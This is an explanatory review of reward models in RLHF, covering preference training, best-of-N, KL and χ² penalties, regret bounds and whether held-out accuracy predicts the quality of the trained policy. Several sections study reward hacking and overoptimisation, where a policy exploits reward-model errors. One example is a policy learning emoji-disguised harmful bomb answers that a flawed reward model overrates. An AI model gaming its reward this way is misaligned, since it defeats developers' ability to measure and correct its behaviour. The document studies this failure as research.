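# Reward models as learned proxies for human preference: how their flaws limit the models trained on them, and how well they transfer between domains

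## How a reward model is trained and what it is used for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a judge, usually a person, has marked the better one, so that it learns to give that answer the higher score. They can then use the scores in place of further judgements, either to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers it has written. Researchers call this language model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

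Developers want good answers, and the score (the proxy reward) is an estimate of how good an answer is (the gold reward). In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual assumption that a gold reward exists but cannot be observed directly, and that training raises the proxy in the hope that the gold reward rises with it.

### Why a learned score replaces the human judge

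Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than people can give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where a system can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Paying people to rate all of it would cost too much, so they showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the system on it while people continued to compare new clips.

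Contractors took three to five seconds on the average comparison, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. A hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no one had a reward function, from about 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

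Five years later, a team at OpenAI used the same idea to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, for which the team hired about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and much of the later work used it as a template.

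### From comparisons to scores

The InstructGPT team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. To build the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and had the network output a single number instead.

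To learn from pairs, the network needs a rule that connects two scores to a choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

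Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under this rule. For each pair the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the judge actually chose:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the judge also chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the judge chose B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the score gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the judge rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the model changes most on pairs it gets wrong. The formula doesn't account for judges who make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

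Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of a reward model's scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, and because judges only compare answers to the same prompt, a model could add a different constant for every prompt without changing its loss. A score of 5 on a request for a poem and a score of 3 on a tax question therefore do not show that the poem was the better piece of work. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero, which fixes the overall level but not the level for each prompt. Comparisons do constrain the size of the gaps between scores, because doubling a gap of 1 raises the predicted chance that a judge prefers the higher-scored answer from 73% to 88%, and the data can show which prediction fits better.

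People often disagree about which of two responses is better. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some of the contractors' labels predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

Labels can also come from sources other than human judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test set for reward models, lists known correct answers and the verdicts of other language models as sources. The loss function is the same whatever the source.

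### Choosing answers and training on scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't require training the policy further. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Generating the answers takes about N times as much compute as generating one.

Picking the top answer changes the distribution of what users see, and the usual measure of that change is the KL divergence. For each answer the new procedure might give, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability; the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new procedure's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N the standard formula is

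KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat.

If all possible answers are ranked by score, each has a position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of N samples falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). This density is also the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-N to its probability under ordinary sampling. The average logarithm of the ratio under best-of-N is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/N, giving log N − (N − 1)/N.

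The formula gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, about 5.9 for N = 1,000, and about 10 for N = 60,000. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about four nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The procedure can at most return the good answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when every single answer is so improbable that the N samples rarely contain a repeat. This is usually true of long free-form answers, but not of one-word answers to yes-or-no questions. The same paper shows that, by the reward model's own scores, the chosen answer beats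 a fresh sample from the original model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% with four samples.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (PPO, for InstructGPT) adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with better-than-expected scores more likely. Repeating this over many thousands of answers trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so a user then needs only one sample.

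Left to itself, the process can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, into kinds of answer that no judge ever compared. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance. The policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π from π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward goes on rising while the gold reward falls.

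To illustrate the penalty, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting policy gives each answer half the time, the better one scores 1, the worse one scores 0, and β is 1. A policy that doesn't change has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. One that always gives the better answer has a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.69, for a net of 0.31. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, with an average reward of 0.73, a penalty of 0.11 and a net of 0.62. In general, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If β falls to 0.1, the better answer's share rises above 99.99%. The undetermined constant for each prompt doesn't affect the ideal policy, because it multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels, and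 it doesn't affect best-of-N either.

Malik and colleagues mention that developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the high-scoring examples and discarding the rest.

### Outcome, process and generative reward models, and verifiable rewards

The reward models described so far are outcome reward models, which give one score to a whole answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If a ten-line algebra solution has a sign error in line four and a second error in line seven that cancels it, an outcome model trained on final answers will probably score the solution highly because the final answer is correct. A process model should mark down lines four and seven, but training it requires a person or an automated system to label individual lines, which is much more work than labeling final answers.

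Reward models also differ in how they produce a score. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, while a generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. The generative reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a training recipe from NVIDIA, reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), scalar models do very well on benchmarks, but their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias, while generative models are easier to interpret but vary more between runs.

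Some tasks need no learned judge because the reward can come from a check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against tests. Such rewards are called verifiable. In one competitive-programming environment in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the system compiles the policy's C++ program, runs it on the problem's tests and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Verifiable rewards can still involve learned judgement. For mathematics and science questions in the same paper, another language model decided whether an answer matched the reference.

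Rubrics fall between the two. A rubric lists explicit criteria for a given prompt, and a language model checks them one by one. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to medicine, science and other fields where a response can't be judged by a single final answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still classes them as proxies, since a policy can satisfy the listed criteria without giving a better answer.

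### Where learned reward models remain in use

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage in making a language model. Learned reward models are still used where such checks cannot be. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used verifiable rewards in the main stage of reinforcement learning, then RLHF in the last stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For the model's successor, NVIDIA ran both at once, sending each sample to either a verifier or a reward model. It also trained a separate chat specialist, mainly by RLHF, and distilled its behaviour into the final system. During the specialist's RLHF training, a generative reward model compared each answer with a fixed one from another developer's model.

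The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has gone further in replacing the older design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses simple rules and test cases where answers are easy to check. For everything else, it has replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy network itself serves as this reward model, learning to assess answers while it learns to write them. DeepSeek reports that this method still needs human labels, but very few.

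Some smaller training recipes still use scalar reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an RLHF stage in which the developers collected no new human labels and used scores from a publicly available eight-billion-parameter reward model. They excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts from that stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints.

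Some experimental evidence supports continuing to use reward models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of reward separately within one training recipe. Policies trained with a verifier soon stopped improving on open-ended tasks, regardless of the training prompts, while those trained with a reward model gained more as the prompts became more open-ended. The experiments covered only single answers written without extended reasoning, so they provide little evidence about long agentic tasks.

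### Measuring true quality with a simulated judge

A reward model learns whatever its labels favour, including mistakes, and the policy then learns to produce more of it. This raises the worry that poor judgements must result in a poor finished model.

To test that worry, a researcher has to know the gold reward, which is missing in practice. Asking people to judge every version of every policy would bring back the expense that reward models are meant to avoid. Christiano and colleagues got around this in games and simulated robot tasks, which have a true score, unlike open-ended text. In some runs, a program answered each comparison by looking up which clip had scored higher.

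*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the standard of true quality. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against a proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model at each stage. Because scoring only required running a network, they could vary the size of the proxy or the amount of data and measure how each affected the gold reward.

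A drawback of this setup is that it defines "true quality" as the score of one network, the gold model, which was trained on the choices of a few dozen contractors. If that network overrates long answers, the experiment counts long answers as better. The gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture and may share errors, and a policy that exploits an error common to both will be scored as an improvement. The labels were also more consistent than human labels. They always favored the answer the gold model scored higher, however small the margin, whereas InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

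The game experiments give a rough idea of how much better results look with clean labels from a program than with human labels. On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. On one robot task, human labels worked better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

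## Whether a policy can be better than its reward model

People often say that a policy can't be better than its reward model, which can mean at least three things. One is that if every score is nearly right, the policy will be nearly as good as it could be, which is true. Another is that the same holds if the scores are nearly right on average, which is false in general. A third is that the policy can never do a task better than the people or models that judged it. This is also false, although some kinds of mistake by a judge do limit how well the policy can do.

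The two claims about scores concern regret, which is how much gold reward developers lose by optimising the proxy instead of the gold reward directly. The claim about judges concerns how often a policy succeeds at a task.

### Small errors on every answer

Suppose that the reward model's score for every possible answer lies within ε of the gold reward. Write J(π) for the average gold reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average proxy reward. Let π* be the policy with the highest gold reward and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy reward. The regret splits into three terms:

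J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the reward model undervalues the best policy, which is at most ε. The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher proxy reward than π̂. The last bracket is the amount by which the reward model overvalues π̂, which is also at most ε. The regret is therefore at most 2ε.

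If ε = 0.05, a reward model can score two answers 0.75 and 0.76 when their gold rewards are 0.80 and 0.71, and still be within its margin on both. A policy trained on it learns to give the second answer, whose gold reward is 0.09 lower, just under the limit of 0.10. The same argument works when developers subtract a KL penalty and measure regret on the penalised objective, because the penalty is the same under both rewards and cancels when the two objectives are compared for the same policy.

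The bound can be far too pessimistic, since adding a constant to every score makes them all wrong without changing which policy is best. A tighter bound uses M, the difference between the errors on the most overvalued and most undervalued answers. Subtracting the midpoint of these two errors from every score leaves errors of at most M/2, so the original bound then limits the regret to M.

A policy that has moved only a little from its starting point has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) bounds the change in the gap between proxy and gold reward by M√(KL/2), where M is the spread of the errors. For best-of-4, where the KL divergence is at most 0.64 nats, a spread of 0.1 can change the gap by at most 0.057. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives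 a similar limit for best-of-N. If every proxy score is within ε of the gold reward, the gain in gold reward falls short of the gain in proxy reward by at most 0.5ε at N = 2, 1.89ε at N = 100, and 2ε at any N.

A reward model that is accurate everywhere guarantees a good policy, but no developer can check that a model is, because there are too many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of possible 100-token answers has 470 digits.

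### Small errors on average

Developers can measure a reward model's average error on a sample of answers, usually from the starting policy. But the outer brackets of the decomposition concern the answers of the best policy and the trained policy, and a reward model that is accurate on the sample can be badly wrong on those answers.

Best-of-N shows how much an average error can grow. It can return a particular answer only if at least one of the N samples is that answer. If the policy gives the answer with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np. Dividing the exact probability by p, as Beirami and colleagues do, gives a limit on how many times more likely the answer can become. At N = 100, the limit is about 95 times for an answer with a probability of 0.001 and about 10 times for one with a probability of 0.1.

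Best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the average error under best-of-N is at most N times the average error under ordinary sampling. If the average error under ordinary sampling is 0.05, this bound is 1 at N = 20 and 5 at N = 100. If gold rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is useless from N = 20 onward.

How much the policy really loses depends on where the errors fall. Here are three reward models with an average error of 0.05:

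- One is wrong by 0.05 on every answer, so the regret is at most 0.10.
- One gives a perfect score to the 5% of answers that are worthless and scores the rest correctly, none of them above 0.9. A batch of 100 samples contains at least one of the worthless answers 99.4% of the time, and the reward model picks it. The starting policy gave a worthless answer one time in twenty, and best-of-100 gives one almost every time.
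- One gives a score of 0 to the 5% of answers that are perfect and scores the rest correctly, many of them at 0.9. Best-of-100 misses the perfect answers and returns one worth 0.9, a loss of 0.1.

Overvaluing a few bad answers is much more dangerous than undervaluing a few good ones, because selection seeks out high scores.

A measure that gives more weight to large errors yields a tighter bound. Using the mean squared error ε², Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that reward-model error adds at most about √(N·ε²) to the regret of best-of-N. If every score is wrong by 0.05, this gives 0.5 at N = 100 rather than 5. For the reward model that overvalues worthless answers, ε² is 0.05 and the bound is 2.2, which still guarantees nothing. They also constructed cases in which the regret grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof couldn't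 remove this growth.

Their full bound has another part, which shrinks as N grows, because a small batch may not contain a good answer. The number of samples needed depends on coverage, which is how readily the starting policy produces the answers a better policy would give. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the starting one, averaged over the better policy's answers. Call this average C. They prove that any method of choosing among samples will, in some cases, lose at least ¼√(C·ε²), which is 0.125 when C = 100 and ε = 0.05.

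The most defensible version of the claim that a reward model limits how good its policy can be is probably that the limit also depends on the starting policy. The same reward model can therefore be good enough for one policy but not for another.

Similar factors appear in reinforcement learning work that predates RLHF for chatbots. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) bounds regret by the distance between two reward functions multiplied by a factor K, which must be larger the more the policy's behaviour departs from the data used to compute the distance.

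### Low error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem for reinforcement learning in general. It defines an error-regret mismatch as a case where a reward model has low error on its data but produces a policy with high regret.

In an online summary of the research, Lukas Fluri defines when a data distribution is safe for training a reward model. The definition uses a permitted average error ε, as a fraction of the reward's range, and a regret limit L, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

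The encouraging theorem is that a distribution is safe if it gives every possible situation and action some probability and the reward model's average error, ε, is small enough. As ε approaches zero, the scores must become accurate everywhere, including on rare answers, and eventually the reward model has the same best policies as the gold reward.

The difficulty is that ε has to be very small. If the average error is ε, the error on an answer that makes up a share p of the data can be as large as ε/p. The threshold Fluri and colleagues derive is therefore proportional to the probability of the rarest case in the data, and at most that probability times L/√2. If the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit L is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. They show that their threshold can't be improved by more than a factor of √2.

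The discouraging theorem fixes ε first, as a developer with a test set would. The data are then unsafe if there is a policy with regret of at least L whose behaviour makes up less than a fraction ε of the data. The proof constructs a reward model that gives this behaviour a very high score and is correct everywhere else. Its average error is low because the data contain so little of that behaviour.

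Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data contain correctly labeled refusals and ordinary harmful answers, but almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could score the emoji answers highly with hardly any effect on its measured error, and the policy could learn to write them.

Adding cat emojis to the data doesn't solve the problem if there are many other strange styles. With ε = 0.05, twenty bad policies with no behaviour in common are enough to make every data distribution unsafe, because their shares of the data can't all exceed 5%.

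Fluri and colleagues also found the exact conditions under which training without a penalty is safe, expressed as a set of linear inequalities on the data distribution. Computing these inequalities requires knowing the gold reward, so they are useful only in small examples.

### Whether a penalty restores the guarantee

The KL penalty in RLHF should keep a policy close to answers that the reward model has seen. Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees that training improves on the starting policy, provided that the data cover every case and the starting policy isn't already optimal for the gold reward minus the penalty. But for any fixed error and penalty weight, data distributions that contain too little of the worst policy's behaviour are still unsafe.

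Fluri and colleagues prove a separate theorem for RLHF with Bradley–Terry preferences, a KL penalty and answers sampled from the starting policy. Under these conditions, the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this to hold in practice because language models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

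A calculation shows why the KL penalty can fail. Suppose the starting policy gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in a million times. That answer is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 1. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the harmful answer a 3, which is possible because most reward models have no upper limit on their scores. The average error is three millionths, and the harmful answer appears in about two of every million training pairs. With β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the harmful answer's odds by e^20, or about 485 million, and gives it 99.8% of the time.

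The KL penalty fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. Huang and colleagues recommend a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of that change. With this penalty and the same β, the harmful answer's probability in the example would rise from one in a million to 21 in a million. They prove that, for a given mean squared error and coverage, a well-chosen χ² penalty achieves the lowest possible regret up to a constant factor. They also prove that the KL penalty can fail to do so whatever its weight.

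*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler remedy. Instead of returning the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples, a developer could return a random one of the top 100. Choosing at random from the top tenth makes no answer more than about ten times as likely as it was before selection, however many samples the developer draws. But the reward model would score the returned answer above a fresh sample only about 95% of the time, rather than 99.9%.

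Sriraman and Block also dispute how much the pessimistic results for best-of-N matter. Those results concern average gold reward, which a rare answer with an enormous reward can dominate. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the chosen answer beats one from the starting policy, and by that standard best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. Their measure suits a chatbot whose answers users compare, but it seems less suitable for the bomb example, where one terrible answer matters more than many slightly better ones. Even by their measure, best-of-N can perform poorly when N is too large.

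The results in Fluri and colleagues' paper are all worst-case. One bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The results do show that a low test error doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Experiments that track gold reward during optimisation are needed to find out how often real policies run into such errors.

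### Surpassing the judge

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) states that a model cannot improve beyond its judge's ability to tell better outputs from worse ones. A simple example shows that this claim needs qualifying.

A model answers questions correctly 40% of the time. It writes two independent answers to each question, and a judge picks one. When exactly one answer is correct, the judge picks it 70% of the time.

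- Both answers are right 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and the judge can't go wrong.
- Both are wrong 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the judge can't help.
- One is right and one is wrong 48% of the time, and the judge picks the right one in 70% of these cases, or 33.6% of all cases.

The success rate rises from 40% to 49.6%. In general, if the model is right with probability p and the judge with probability a, the gain is p(1 − p)(2a − 1), which is positive whenever the judge is right more than half the time.

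The judge's 70% is a share of comparisons and the model's 40% is a share of questions, so neither limits the other. A judge who couldn't answer any of the questions might still recognise the better of two answers 70% of the time.

Now suppose training makes the model as good as the chosen answers, and the process repeats. If the judge is still right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the model's success rate rises from 49.6% to 59.6%, then 69.2%, then 77.8%. By the fourth round the model is right more often than its judge, and its success rate keeps rising towards 100%.

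The result changes if the judge makes the same mistakes each time. Suppose the judge always picks the right answer on 70% of the questions and always picks the wrong one on the other 30%. The first round again gives 49.6%, because the model succeeds on 64% of attempts at the questions the judge gets right and on 16% of attempts at the others. With repetition, the model approaches 100% on the questions the judge gets right and zero on the others, so its overall success rate approaches 70%. In this case the judge's accuracy does limit the model's, and measuring the judge's accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish this case from the one with no such limit.

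Under Reddy M and Karmakar's own assumptions, a policy can also keep improving with a weak judge. They assume that proxy and gold scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, so the expected gain in gold reward from best-of-N is ρ times the gain in proxy reward. With ρ = 0.5, picking the best of 100 answers raises gold quality by 1.25 standard deviations, about as much as a perfect judge would achieve with six answers. A weak judge needs more answers to produce the same gain, but in this model improvement never stops. They acknowledge that real reward models can do worse, because gold quality sometimes falls under heavy optimisation, which their formula never predicts.

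### Why judging can be easier than producing

These gains require a judge who can recognise good work without necessarily being able to do it. In some mathematical problems, checking an answer appears to be much easier than finding one. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route takes one pass along it, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models learned to check such cycles accurately without being able to produce them.

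A similar argument may apply to less formal tasks. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that for many practical problems the rule for scoring answers is simpler than the policy for writing them, and so takes fewer examples to learn. For example, a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons by judges who had to recognise a backflip but did not have to work out which forces to apply to each joint.

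Some evidence comes from hard mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step of solutions by three language models, and the models then checked their own steps. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model with no skill at checking could make the two shares equal by approving every step, so only the excess is evidence of an ability to find errors.

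Judging also seems to help in fiction, where there is no correct answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), choosing the better of two drafts raised win rates on a fiction-writing benchmark above 50%, and choosing from more drafts raised them further. The gains were larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

### When the gain shrinks or reverses

In the two-answer example, a judge with 50% accuracy leaves the success rate at 40%. A judge with 30% accuracy lowers it to 30.4%, and repeated training would make the model worse each round.

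Many training systems use a judge that accepts or rejects single answers instead of comparing two. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed mathematically that training with such a judge improves the policy if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and harms it if the reverse is true. A judge that accepts 60% of wrong answers therefore still helps if it accepts 80% of correct ones, but makes the policy less accurate if it accepts only 50% of them. They also trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python, adding artificial errors to the rewards, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as predicted.

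*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much such errors reduce performance. With a checker that wrongly accepted 30% of bad programs and wrongly rejected 30% of good ones, the policy's average unit-test reward peaked at 0.869, compared with 0.892 when both error rates were 5%. But a checker that was wrong half the time in both directions, and so gave no information about correctness, still produced a peak of 0.781. Much of the policy's ability therefore didn't come from the checker's verdicts, so the 0.869 is not a clear case of a policy surpassing a checker that is right 70% of the time. Most of these figures also rest on a single run.

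These experiments used fixed error rates, but a real judge's error rates change as the policy improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the judges caught far fewer of their errors, though they became slightly better at accepting correct answers. On some problems, and with some strong writers, GPT-4o as the judge improved the results no more than a much smaller model did, and neither improved them much.

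The assumption that a judge stays 70% accurate from round to round is therefore optimistic. Suppose the model in the example has reached 80%, and its remaining mistakes are so convincing that the judge picks the right answer in only 45% of mixed pairs. Another round of selection by the same judge would lower the model's success rate to 78.4%, although earlier rounds had raised it.

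## Accuracy on held-out comparisons as a measure of quality

Developers rarely know how far a reward model's scores are from the gold reward. What they have is preference pairs, so they keep some of these out of training and count how often the reward model ranks a pair as its label does. That share is the reward model's accuracy. For n held-out pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻,

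accuracy = (number of pairs with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / n.

When a test compares two answers, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Some tests instead set one chosen answer against several rejected ones and count a success only if the reward model scores the chosen answer above all the others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its general definition of accuracy. With three rejected answers, guessing gives 25%, so figures from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

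Disagreement among judges keeps accuracy below 100% even for an excellent reward model. If every pair were equally hard, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would mean that each of them sided with the majority about 84% of the time. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would then score only about 84% against one contractor's labels.

### What accuracy leaves out

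Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores in each comparison. Ranking an answer worth 0.80 below one worth 0.79 lowers accuracy as much as ranking it below a worthless one. A mistake among the best answers also counts the same as a mistake among the worst.

Two of the reward models in the previous section have the same accuracy but very different effects on best-of-100. One gave a perfect score to the worthless 5% of answers, which ruins best-of-100. The other gave a zero to the perfect 5%, which does little harm. If two answers are drawn at random, exactly one comes from the misjudged 5% in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Both reward models get those pairs wrong and the rest right, so both are about 90% accurate.

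For best-of-2, the outcome depends on how accurately the reward model ranks mixed pairs (one correct answer and one wrong), as the two-answer example in the previous section showed. As N grows, the outcome depends increasingly on the highest scores that correct and wrong answers each receive, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026).

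Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a reward model is used to choose the highest-scoring of N sampled answers. The correct answers' scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong answers' scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the reward model scores the correct one higher 71% of the time. But 74% of the answers that score above 4 are wrong, and when N is in the thousands, the chosen answer nearly always scores above 4. A second reward model has the same means but a standard deviation of 1.27 for both kinds of answer. It is also 71% accurate, but 92% of the answers it scores above 4 are correct. As N increases, the probability that the chosen answer is correct tends to zero with the first reward model and to 100% with the second.

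Such failures seem to be uncommon at the values of N that developers normally use. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which more samples eventually made best-of-N worse, although the reward model was 83% accurate. They then examined 65 combinations of task and real reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. More samples rarely did harm, and only in code generation. A statistic calculated from only the top-scoring answers was about as good as ordinary accuracy at predicting where limiting N would help. However, a pool of 32 answers can't reveal faults in much rarer ones, so we can infer little from these results about heavier optimisation.

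### Ten reward models with known shares of wrong labels

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest test of accuracy as a predictor. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model as the standard for true quality, but they did so with ten different reward models. They trained all ten from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

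For each combination they compared a policy optimised for the proxy, π̂, with one optimised for the gold reward model under identical settings, π*. With J for average gold reward and π₀ for the starting policy, their measure is the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(π̂) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

If the starting policy averages 2, the gold-trained policy 5 and the proxy-trained policy 4.1, the ratio is 2.1/3, or 0.7. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means the proxy-trained policy did as well as the gold-trained one, 0 means it did no better than the starting policy, and a negative ratio means it did worse than the starting policy.

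Wen and colleagues optimised policies by best-of-1,280 sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty, using 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a common test set for reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the ratio that accuracy accounts for, about 56% for best-of-N and 41% for PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

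The same study also tested picking the most accurate reward model. A pick scores 1 if it yields the best policy, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, whereas a random pick from nine reward models would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is therefore much better than choosing at random, but it often misses the best reward model.

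Under one simple assumption, accuracy would predict everything. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the share of any proxy gain that is real depends only on accuracy a. Wen and colleagues worked out this relationship numerically, but it also has a short formula:

real share = sin²(π(a − ½)),

where π is the number. The share is 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75%, and 90% at 90%. Some of their best-of-N results fell well away from this curve. With one reward model as gold, the gold reward hardly dropped even under heavy optimisation. With another, it eventually fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies with similar accuracy. The noise in these reward models was evidently not independent of the answer, although the label errors behind it were random.

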